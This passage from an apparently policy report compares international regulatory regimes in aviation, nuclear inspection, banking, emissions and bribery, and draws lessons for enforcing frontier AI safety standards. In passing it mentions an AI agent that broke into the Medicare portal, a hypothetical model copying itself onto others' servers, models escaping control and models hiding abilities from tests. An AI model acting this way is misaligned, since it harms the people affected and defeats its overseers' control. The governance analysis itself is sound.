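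Governments also sometimes withhold evidence of one another's violations. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they kept the evidence secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that governments that enforce rules publicise violations selectively, because publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many countries break it. A foreign intelligence service that discovered a regulator was ignoring violations by AI companies might therefore tell nobody.

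The IAEA has a partial remedy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a huge nuclear weapons programme from the agency's inspectors. Afterwards the agency began to rely less on its own inspections and more on information from others (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Some of that information came from intelligence services, which worried about exposing their informants and methods, so the agency had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, limited the material to a few people and punished breaches of confidentiality. Governments could also brief the director general in private. An organisation that works this way can check a tip against other sources or send inspectors, then publish its conclusion without the sensitive details.

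Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) found that stronger protection of intelligence at the IAEA led to more sharing by governments and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The agency gained other powers in the same period, so it is harder to attribute the drop in facilities to secrecy alone. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) similarly concluded that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but critical to effective verification. The agency risks its reputation, among other things. After a graph leaked to the Associated Press in 2012, the Carnegie Endowment warned that careless vetting or handling of outside information would seriously compromise the agency's credibility.

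An AI body could copy these procedures, and they would probably work well for tips about other countries' labs. They would do less to get a national regulator to share its own files on the labs it oversees. As Carnegie and Carson note, a government has no reason to submit evidence against itself or its friends, however securely the body would store it. A government can also choose which rivals to expose, which gives countries with good intelligence services a quiet influence over whom the central body investigates.

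Still, a secure channel would make a government's silence more suspicious. A government with a good reason for closing a case could explain it in confidence, so other members could fairly question a refusal to do so.

Leaks were rare at the organisations that Carnegie and Carson studied. But one official admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. This might be tolerable in a trade dispute, where keeping out most countries is enough. For frontier AI, the few that got in could well be the rivals a lab most needed to keep its methods from.

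Another partial remedy is a check that reveals only whether a developer kept a rule. Both sides inspect a piece of code, which then runs on the developer's private data and shows the other side only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks the current tools are probably good enough to protect commercial secrets, but would not rely on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The tools also work only for questions that someone can express in code. A program might confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, but it can't determine whether a regulator had good reasons for ignoring a whistleblower.

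### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long mostly trusted foreign regulators instead of repeating their work. Under this form of mutual recognition, the regulator in the manufacturer's country examines a new aircraft in full, and the others accept most of its findings. This can save a lot of time. China used to certify Western aircraft only just before delivery, which often left finished planes parked for a year or longer, according to The Air Current. Air China received its first Boeing 737 MAX a week after China and the United States expanded their regulatory agreement.

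The EU has had an aviation safety agreement with the United States since 2011. When the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the 737 MAX under this agreement, it concentrated on the new features it had heard about, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). EASA looked closely at the new engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers, and relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for much of the rest.

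EASA missed MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Nobody had properly told EASA that MCAS was new or critical. EASA and the FAA both approved the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA didn't understand MCAS well either. After the crashes, it convened a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) made up of its own staff and experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing and may have had too few specialists of its own on the project. Some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects. MCAS had become much more aggressive during development, but the certification documents did not reflect the change. The draft manual for flight crews also no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board responsible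 for pilot training was not fully aware of it.

Most aviation authorities delegate some work to manufacturers, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) did not object to the practice itself. But it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the certification work. By trusting the FAA, Europe was also partly trusting Boeing, under conditions it had not examined.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued emergency instructions for pilots, and EASA, still following the FAA's lead, endorsed them the same day. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

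China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. On 11 March 2019 it ordered its airlines to stop flying all 96 of theirs, and Indonesia announced that it would halt flights from the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). EASA followed on 12 March. Even after the European ban, the FAA repeated that it saw no safety issue (Bloomberg, 2019). It did not ground the aircraft until 13 March, by which time no other authority in the world still allowed the aircraft to fly, according to Polek's *U.S. Grounds Remaining Boeing Max 8s and 9s* (2019).

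The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* described China's order to ground the plane as a challenge to American authority in aviation. The two countries were in a trade war, so safety may not have been China's only motive, but America's European allies also grounded it a day later.

JATR's findings point mainly to a failure of competence. The FAA's slowness to ground the aircraft could suggest that it was unwilling to act, but investigators did not yet know why the second aircraft had crashed, and the FAA may have wanted evidence first. JATR's summary describes an agency that knew too little about MCAS, not one that lied about it. A foreign regulator can likewise report honestly and still omit important information.

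EASA then did much of the work again. About 20 of its experts spent around 20 months on the 737 Max, according to EASA (2020). They reviewed the entire flight control system, audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight computer, and ran their own simulator sessions. EASA also sent its own pilots and engineers to fly the certification tests. *Europe's 737 Max test-flight plan highlights rift with FAA* (Gates, 2019) had described this plan as a sign of a rift between EASA and the FAA.

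The repeated checks found problems besides MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down, without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have ruled this out. Some simulated failures also did not match the results in Boeing's documents. EASA prohibited one kind of high-precision navigation because its tests with faulty sensors did not fully support allowing it.

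EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA published its approval. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had carried out its own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others" for them. But for one type of failure, according to a footnote in EASA's report, it relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic had limited access to Boeing's simulator.

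In AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), Ky predicted a "very strong change" in the relationship between the regulators. In AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), he said the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved, and promised a more independent role in future.

Doing the same for AI would be hard. Twenty people working for twenty months is about 33 years of work, and the developer might replace a frontier model before the review was over. Boeing cooperated because it needed EASA's permission to sell and fly in Europe, and the aircraft stayed on the ground while EASA examined it. An AI model could keep running in its developer's lab during a review.

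Certifying countries would have only partly protected against this failure. Examiners might well have noticed that the FAA had too few specialists, but they would have been unlikely to find MCAS.

### Allies and rivals

The United States and the EU are allies, and their aviation regulators had worked together for decades. Allies still need fewer formal checks on each other than rivals do. Trager and colleagues consider a club in which a few aligned countries set AI standards together. Its members would be more willing to share information and to accept each other's judgement when they couldn't share it.

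An American regulator might tell its British counterpart that it had closed a case for reasons too sensitive to put in writing. The British officials might accept this if they had known the Americans for years and could complain privately if it kept happening. The two countries might need only a secure channel and an exchange of staff. If the Chinese regulator sent the Americans the same message, they would want proof, which might require inspectors or technical checks that neither country yet trusts.

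Small groups also have fewer regulators to assess. If every member has to judge every other member's regulator, five countries need 20 assessments, while fifty countries need 2,450. A central body that assessed each regulator once for everyone could reduce that to fifty. A worldwide arrangement would struggle without such a body, though a small group can do without one.

Allies, however, are less likely than rivals to expose each other. Carnegie and Carson argue that governments protect their friends from damaging evidence, partly because strong friends make them more secure and partly because private persuasion often works between friends. Britain might say nothing in public about a lax American regulator, while China would have good reason to reveal what it knew. Other countries would then have to decide whether to believe China, and an impartial body could help by checking the accusation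 without having a stake in the quarrel.

Allies may also stop checking because nothing has gone wrong for a while, as EASA's shrinking role before the crashes suggests. To guard against this fairly cheaply, members of an AI club could pick a few of one another's evaluations at random each year and repeat them in full, so that they could find poor ones before an accident happens.

The United States and China would have a harder time building trust than the nuclear powers did. Trager and colleagues observe that the nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the leading AI powers have less in common and may each hope to learn something from inspecting the other. Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War made it politically possible for the IAEA to reform how it handled secrets. Rivals may therefore need somewhat better relations before they can build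 the institutions that would let them trust each other.

A club of allies could start sooner, but it would not cover Chinese labs, and countries left out would have less reason to respect its standards. Trager and colleagues suggest one set of standards for everyone and stricter ones for allies.

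## How much discretion national regulators keep

Countries that adopt the same standard can still apply it very differently, because each has to turn the agreed text into national law, interpret it and choose which companies to investigate. Lawyers call the freedom to make these choices discretion. An AI agreement could leave national regulators six kinds of discretion, some much more useful for safety than others.

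### Six kinds of discretion

A government first chooses a legal instrument. It might write a testing duty into a statute, a licence or a regulator's rulebook. This freedom usually does little harm, and a duty that fits a country's existing law is more likely to survive in its courts. It becomes a problem when a government chooses informal guidance, because companies can ignore the guidance and the government can still tell other countries that it has adopted the standard.

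National regulators interpret vague terms such as "serious risk" or "adequate security". Local knowledge helps, since a model that gives bad medical advice in Swahili matters more in Kenya than in Norway. But Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* that without shared technical standards, one country may class an AI system as low risk while another classes it as high risk. A lenient regulator can reach the low rating just by interpreting the terms generously.

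Countries may also set stricter rules than the agreement requires. Trager and colleagues note that many countries treat the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, as a baseline and add their own safety requirements for foreign planes. These extra requirements generally improve safety, but a government could write a strict rule that in practice affects only foreign competitors.

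National regulators also choose which cases to pursue. A regulator with ten investigators and two hundred complaints has to leave most of the complaints alone, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is setting sensible priorities or doing favours. Penalties are easier to judge, since anyone can compare a published fine with the company's revenue. A regulator needs discretion to treat an honest mistake more gently than a cover-up, but it can also use that discretion to fine a favoured company a trivial sum.

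National regulators can act before the central body does. In 2015 a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport. Trager and colleagues cite this as one country's decision within an international framework, in which ICAO investigates and suggests improvements. Britain did not lift the restriction until 2019, so early action can be expensive for the country affected. But if a model were copying itself onto other people's servers, waiting a week for a committee would probably do more harm.

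Discretion to set stricter rules or act early is the safest kind to leave with national regulators, because they can use it only to do more than the standard requires. Discretion over which cases to pursue and what penalties to set leaves the most room for leniency, but no regulator could work without it. How much room regulators have to interpret the standard depends on how precisely the drafters wrote it.

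### Detailed rules or required outcomes

Drafters can tell companies what to do or what to achieve. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes a similar comparison for frontier AI, between detailed rules and broad principles. According to the paper, detailed rules give more legal certainty and are typically easier to check, but companies may comply only superficially or look for loopholes. Principles encourage companies to invent new safety measures, but they often cost more to enforce, and companies willing to take more risks may do too little to ensure safety.

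Suppose Canada and Japan both adopt an agreement that contains a detailed rule. It requires testing every model above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for two named dangerous capabilities, helping with biological weapons and helping with cyberattacks.

The Canadian regulator might insist that testers try each dangerous task a hundred times with the model's safeguards switched off, while the Japanese regulator might accept a single attempt with the safeguards on. Both would be acting lawfully unless the rule specifies a method. If a model succeeds at a task on 2% of attempts, a hundred attempts have about an 87% chance of revealing the ability, compared with 2% for a single attempt. The regulators could also respond differently to a bad result, because the rule requires a test but not a pass. Canada might block the model under some other law, while Japan might let the developer release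 it.

An outside auditor could still use data centre records to establish which models crossed the threshold, and could check whether the developer has a dated report on each named capability. But a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the threshold and need no test, and developers would not have to test for dangers missing from the list. The auditor might therefore truthfully certify that a company had complied fully even though its model was dangerous.

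Suppose an agreement tells governments to "ensure that no released model gives serious help to attackers". This rule covers models of every size, and kinds of attack the drafters didn't foresee. It also lets regulators in Canada and Japan differ on almost everything. Canada might demand evidence before release, while Japan waits for complaints. Canada might call help serious if it lets a novice do an expert's work, while Japan might count only help that no search engine could provide.

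The auditor would struggle to prove that a regulator had been lenient. Suppose 20 volunteers try a harmless stand-in for an attack using a search engine, and 3 succeed. Another 20 use the model, and 6 succeed. The Canadian regulator says the model doubled the success rate. The Japanese regulator replies that even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 23% of the time. Both are right, so the auditor could not prove that Japan was being lenient. It could prove a failure only in an extreme case, for example if the regulator had done no assessment or had ignored a model that attackers were plainly using.

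Rules that require outcomes can also fail when the technology changes. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, the company was running it internally, so a rule about released models would not have applied. To cover it, the drafters would have had to anticipate dangers inside the lab.

An agreement could combine the two approaches. Wasi and colleagues want laws to define acceptable behaviour and technical standards to specify how companies demonstrate it. A treaty on frontier AI could similarly require the outcome, while a technical body kept a list of minimum tests and revised it every few months. Skipping a test would be a breach that an auditor could prove, but passing every test would not excuse a company whose model went on to help attackers. Wasi and colleagues also warn that a model may respond differently to prompts that nobody tried during certification, a good reason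 not to treat a pass as final.

### How banking regulators do it

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators from major economies, sets minimum standards for banks that operate internationally. Its decisions have no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own law (Basel Committee, 2025).

Its best-known standards concern capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before anyone else's. A bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A €100 business loan at full weight requires €8 of capital. If a government cuts the weight by a quarter, the same loan requires €6, and the country's banks can lend more than their foreign rivals with the same capital. The public may pay later if a bank fails, so the temptation to cut weights resembles the one AI regulators face.

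The Basel Committee has checked its members' rules through peer assessments since 2012. According to the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), experts from other members first compare the rules line by line, then ask whether any difference in wording matters in practice. They estimate how much each departure changes the ratios that a sample of banks reports. Where a Basel standard explicitly offers national regulators a choice, the assessors describe the choice without grading it.

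The assessors are flexible about the form of a rule, but it has to be public, banks and supervisors have to regard it as binding, and a court would generally be expected to uphold it. A stricter rule counts as compliant, but a country can't use it to make up for a weaker rule elsewhere. Assessors record a country's reasons for a departure but don't consider them when grading.

In December 2014, the Basel Committee published grades for the United States and the EU on the same day, in separate reports titled *Assessment of Basel III regulations*.

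| Grade | Parts of the American rules | Parts of the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 | 8 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 2 | 1 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 1 |
| Overall grade | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

The EU was fully compliant on more parts than the United States but did worse overall because its failures were more serious. It had exempted banks from holding capital against one risk in many derivatives trades and let them hold less against loans to small businesses. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that every other jurisdiction assessed by then, except the United States, had received the top grade. European experts sat on the American assessment team and an American sat on the European one, which could have tempted both sides to go easy, but the EU's grade suggests that they mostly didn't.

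American bank regulators proposed rule changes to get a better grade from the Basel Committee. They had put certain Basel requirements into examination manuals that were generally not public, and the assessors refused to count these. On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before the assessment was published, the agencies proposed writing many of the missing requirements into public rules. The Committee extended its cut-off date to take the proposal into account, and the assessors said the grade for that part of the assessment would otherwise have been lower.

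The EU was less willing to change its rules. It disputed several of the assessors' readings of the Basel text, including whether a bank could split a mortgage into a safer part and a riskier part. On the shares of cooperative banks, it argued that the text was vague and left the decision to local authorities, so the assessors should have deferred to European legislators. The bad grade carried no penalty, and the EU kept its discount for small businesses and extended it to larger loans in 2019.

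### Can strictness in one place excuse weakness in another?

American law forbids bank regulators to rely on credit ratings, but the Basel method for securitisations (bundles of loans sold to investors) used them at the time. The American agencies therefore wrote their own formula. The Basel Committee gave it a failing grade, and the agencies replied that it required more capital on average than the Basel method. Carney (2025), in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, makes a broader version of this argument on behalf of the American Bankers Association, a lobby group. Carney wants the Committee to look at the total capital a country's rules require and give credit for stricter rules.

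This argument is reasonable for capital, because an extra dollar of it can absorb a loss from any source. But the assessors had found that the American formula required materially less capital from some large banks, and an average can hide that. Carney also says there would be less need for credit if American regulators repealed the stricter rules, as the association wants.

The argument is much weaker for AI. Excellent tests for biological weapons do nothing to stop a cyberattack, so a country should not be able to use them to make up for weak cyber tests. The Committee's refusal to let strictness in one area excuse weakness in another would suit AI better than it suits banking.

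An AI body should be more reluctant to copy the rest of the Basel system. Basel assessors review a country's rules, but they do not judge its supervision or check whether its banks comply. In July 2023 the Basel Committee (2023) found American rules on stable funding and large exposures largely compliant. Four months earlier, Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed with 31 supervisory warnings still open, by the Federal Reserve's count. The collapse did not contradict the grade, because the assessors did not examine whether American supervisors followed up their warnings. Reviewers of anti-money-laundering systems, by contrast, rate effectiveness as well as law.

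Banking regulation is also slow. Members of the Basel Committee were supposed to apply the final Basel III standards from January 2023, but only 47% had finished by 30 September 2026, according to the Committee. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports that the United States was still taking comments on its version in June 2026. The Committee plans its next assessment of American and European risk weights for 2029, more than fourteen years after the last one. An AI body on that timetable would be assessing rules for models that were no longer in use.

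### Floors, equivalence and duties to explain

The Basel standards are minimums, which countries may exceed but not fall below. Minimum standards suit AI because they leave national regulators free to be stricter and to act early, the two kinds of discretion that help most. But the standards have to cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company develops a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement that applies only to the adapter can backfire, perhaps because the developer then leaves more of the safety work to the adapter. A stronger requirement on both can improve safety and performance together, since each company knows that the other must do its share. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to avoid the politically easy course of regulating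 hospitals and banks that use AI while leaving the developer alone.

Equivalence gives countries more freedom than minimum standards do. Under an equivalence decision, one government accepts that another's rules achieve the same result by different means. The EU might, for example, accept an American licensing system for AI even though its own law has no licences. This leaves national law in place, but the government that grants equivalence has discretion too. In 2019 the European Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty, although Swiss exchange rules had not become any weaker. An AI developer could lose access to a market over an unrelated trade dispute in the same way. A central body that judged equivalence on published criteria would make such exclusions harder.

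Some systems go further and forbid members from repeating one another's checks. Trager and colleagues report that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which manages mutual acceptance of product tests, bars duplicate testing so that governments can't use it to harass foreign companies. Such a ban may be sensible for household appliances, but for frontier AI it would also prohibit the kind of independent re-examination that found further faults in the Boeing 737 MAX.

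A lighter requirement would be for national regulators to explain any departure from the international rules. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, a country that departs from an international standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, which informs the other members. An AI agreement could also require the regulator to give its reason, say what it is doing instead and set a date on which the exception ends. Unlike the Basel assessors, a central body could then weigh the reason and reject a poor one. This duty would work well for differences in written rules, but it would do little about cases that a regulator quietly never opened, unless the regulator also had to explain why it had closed a file or not acted on a serious complaint.

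### Learning from differences, and moving to escape them

National differences can be useful because nobody yet knows the best way to test, for example, whether a model is hiding an ability. If five regulators try five methods, the others can copy whichever finds the most problems, whereas a single worldwide method might be poor for years without anyone noticing. Regulators can only learn this way if they publish comparable results, and serious incidents are so rare that a country with one may just have been luckier than a country with three. The case for experimenting is also strongest when any harm stays in the country that runs the experiment, but a failed experiment with frontier AI may hurt people elsewhere who never agreed to it.

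The main objection to broad national discretion is that companies will move to wherever the rules are laxest. Tshilidzi Marwala makes this case in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), and adds that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of regimes while start-ups often cannot. He proposes that countries recognise each other's core safety standards. Faveri, Shank and colleagues, in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), see deliberately overlapping rules as a way to prevent "regulatory venue shopping". AI companies make the same prediction for a different purpose. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to countries with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes that safety rules must be sacrificed for speed. If OpenAI is right, its prediction supports an international minimum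 standard at least as well as it supports weak national rules.

Companies have sometimes moved to avoid regulation. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. The next day Uber sent the cars by lorry to Arizona, which required no permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators later listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Moving a frontier AI lab to another country is much harder than moving cars to the next state, and threatening to leave is easier than leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

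*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between this risk of relocation and the drawbacks of fragmented rules. Lancieri expects this trade-off to lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though the high stakes may lead others to isolate themselves.

The risk that developers will relocate depends on the rule. A developer that still wants European customers can't escape European product rules by moving, but it might escape training rules without moving any staff, by renting a data centre abroad for one training run. Governments can therefore experiment with rules for products on sale, but they need a shared minimum standard for what happens inside the lab.

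## Why governments decline to enforce

A shared minimum standard does little in a country whose government ignores it. A government that has agreed to test frontier models before their release can fail to enforce this rule in at least five ways. In each case, it may be unable to do better or may not want to.

| What happens | If the government is unable to enforce | If it is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
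| No implementing law | The legislature is deadlocked | The ministry never drafts a bill |
| No staff | AI companies outbid the regulator for engineers | The finance ministry keeps the regulator's budget tiny |
| No cases | Investigators can't get the evidence or can't understand it | A minister asks them to drop the file |
| Token penalties | An old statute caps fines at a trivial sum | The regulator picks the lowest fine it can |
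| Exemptions for favoured firms | Hospitals or the army depend on the firm's product | The government wants to protect a national champion |

Other governments may see the same result, such as a year without a single fine, whether a regulator lacks engineers or its minister won't let it open a case. Money and training can help only with the first problem.

Offering help is a fairly easy way to test whether a government is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules. If a government said it couldn't afford enforcement but turned down the IAIO's optional monitoring of its firms, it would look unwilling, unless it had a good reason to keep foreigners out of its labs.

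### Incapacity or shallow promises

Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which explanation is more common. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically but give reasons to expect it. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they seldom sign one they already want to break. Officials also have little time to reassess whether each rule is worth following, and an official who proposes an outright violation must work hard to persuade others.

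Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches come from vague rules, weak administrations, or social and economic changes that a government couldn't control. Their remedies are clearer texts, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each government is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would also require only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance with a treaty, not a perfect one.

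Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that governments may comply so often because they promise little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

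Downs and colleagues measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. Threatening two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would hold wherever deeper promises are much more tempting to break.

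Chayes and Chayes mention a case that supports their critics. Members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

Compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution, also fits the incapacity explanation poorly. The protocol's text was clear and its members had adequate time, yet those with more capable governments did not comply better.

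International AI commitments have so far been easy to keep. All six signatories of the White House accord could meet its 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor without showing whether they would delay a profitable model. Chayes and Chayes are probably right that lack of capacity explains noncompliance in many countries that would have to build an AI regulator from nothing. But the United States and China, the countries that matter most, have plenty of engineers and lawyers, so the greater worry there is unwillingness to enforce.

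### Two governments, two tables

A simple game shows when governments will choose not to enforce a rule. Countries A and B each have a leading AI developer, and each government chooses whether to enforce an agreed safety rule. Each box lists invented points, A's first and B's second, and more points are better.

| | B enforces | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

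If government B enforces, government A gets 3 points by enforcing and 4 by being lax, because A's developer gains on B's, which has to wait for test results. If B is lax, A gets 1 point by enforcing and 2 by being lax. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2 points when they could have had 3 by enforcing, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

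Now suppose that a government gets only 2.5 points, not 4, for being lax while the other enforces.

| | B enforces | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A is lax** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government now prefers to enforce if the other does. But if A expects B to be lax, A does better by being lax too, so the two countries can get stuck at 2 points each because neither trusts the other to enforce. With these numbers, A should enforce only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will. This is an assurance game, and the governments mainly need evidence about each other, for example from inspections or shared test results.

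In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence isn't enough, because A would want to be lax even if it knew for certain that B was enforcing. A penalty could change A's decision if it were larger than the 1 point A gains by being lax. A penalty of 1.5 points for being lax while the other government enforces would turn the first table into the second. The governments would then still need to reassure each other.

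B could impose the penalty itself by becoming lax too. A would gain 1 point in the first round and lose 1 in every later round that B stayed lax. This deters A only if the later rounds matter to it. A government that expects the first country with very powerful AI to stay ahead permanently has little reason to fear later retaliation.

### Which table fits AI

Whether a government enforces international AI rules depends largely on how dangerous it thinks lax enforcement would be for its own citizens. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar choice for AI companies. The companies all settle on safe development if cutting corners is risky enough, and they all cut corners if the risk is low enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist.

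The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose the 4 points for being the only lax country assume that nothing goes wrong, and that a disaster would cost that country 10 points. An extra 10% chance of disaster would eliminate the advantage over enforcing, and an extra 15% would reduce the 4 points to 2.5. Two officials who agreed about everything else could still face different games if one put the extra risk at 5% and the other at 15%.

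A disaster would probably hurt the other country as well. If one lax country is enough to cause it, B loses the same amount whether or not it enforces, so B's choice doesn't change. If a second lax country would double the risk, B is better off enforcing even when A is lax.

A government that mainly expects scattered incidents, many of them abroad, is likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. The Medicare breach didn't harm Americans in a way that would make their government slow down OpenAI. A government that fears a model escaping everyone's control is closer to being in an assurance game, because its own citizens would suffer too. But a large enough military advantage could still outweigh that fear.

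The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If A faces the prisoner's dilemma and B the assurance game, inspections will only confirm B's suspicion that A is lax. An agreement would need penalties strong enough to deter whichever government worries less. Convincing evidence of danger could reduce the need for penalties by making laxity look less attractive.

### Banks with two supervisors

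Governments rarely admit to being lenient, so researchers need to compare regulators that apply the same rules to the same companies. American banking comes close to allowing this comparison. After a 1994 law, federal and state regulators took turns examining many banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller ones. Because the turns followed a set schedule, federal regulators were no more likely than state regulators to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

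*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The ratings run from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in extreme difficulty. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made more of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The two differed most in rating management, where examiners have the most discretion.

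Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. In states with more lenient supervisors, more banks failed, and more could not repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and that unemployment explained more of the difference than anything else they tested. Shortages of money and trained staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. These findings partly support both sides of the argument about compliance, because the supervisors were partly short of resources and partly reluctant to hurt their local economy.

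The rotating banks were mostly small, and all had one of the two best ratings at their previous examination, so the results may not apply to a giant company. The link between leniency and bank failures is only a correlation, and a weak economy could cause both.

CSBS (2018), the association of state bank supervisors, also objected that state and federal staff often examine a bank together, so the resulting rating generally can't be attributed to either side alone. But Agarwal and colleagues got the same results after leaving out the larger banks where joint examinations were normal.

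A national regulator would probably be most tempted to enforce rules leniently against its own country's AI companies when the economy was weak and those companies were among the few still hiring.

### Diesel cars

A new car model needs approval from only one EU country, chosen by the manufacturer, and the others have to accept that approval. Shipowners can likewise register their ships in countries that inspect lightly, and critics have accused Ireland of being lenient with the American technology companies based there.

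In 2007 the EU banned most "defeat devices", which weaken a car's pollution controls outside the official test, and required member governments to set penalties for using them. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using such a device. The company's software recognised the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. About 11 million cars had the software, most of them in Europe, where no approval authority had caught it.

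European authorities failed to enforce the limits partly because they relied on a laboratory test that Volkswagen's software was designed to pass. But in 2011 the EU's own research centre measured far more nitrogen oxides from diesel cars on the road than in the laboratory, so the authorities had a reason to look further. The American case began when a university team in West Virginia ran road tests and found one Volkswagen emitting at least 15 times the legal limit.

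After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, governments could less easily claim that they were unable to enforce the rules. In December 2016 the European Commission opened legal cases against seven of them. It accused the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania of having no proper penalties in their law, and Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom of not using theirs against Volkswagen. Months earlier, German officials had complained that some Fiat models seemed to reduce their pollution controls after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. The Italian government, which had approved the cars, defended Fiat.

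Germany forced Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars, and in 2018 German prosecutors made it pay €1 billion over 10.7 million vehicles, or about €93 each. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 cars, or about $7,300 each, on top of the cost of buying cars back. American prosecutors also charged the company with obstructing justice, so the two penalties don't cover quite the same conduct. Still, the United States, which imported the cars, punished the company much more heavily than Germany, which made them.

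### Bribery abroad

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires members to prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials. Enforcing it resembles enforcing AI rules on a developer whose models cause harm abroad. A bribe wins contracts and jobs for the company's home country, while most of the damage falls on the country whose official took the money.

To prevent this, Article 5 forbids members from letting national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the company influence an investigation.

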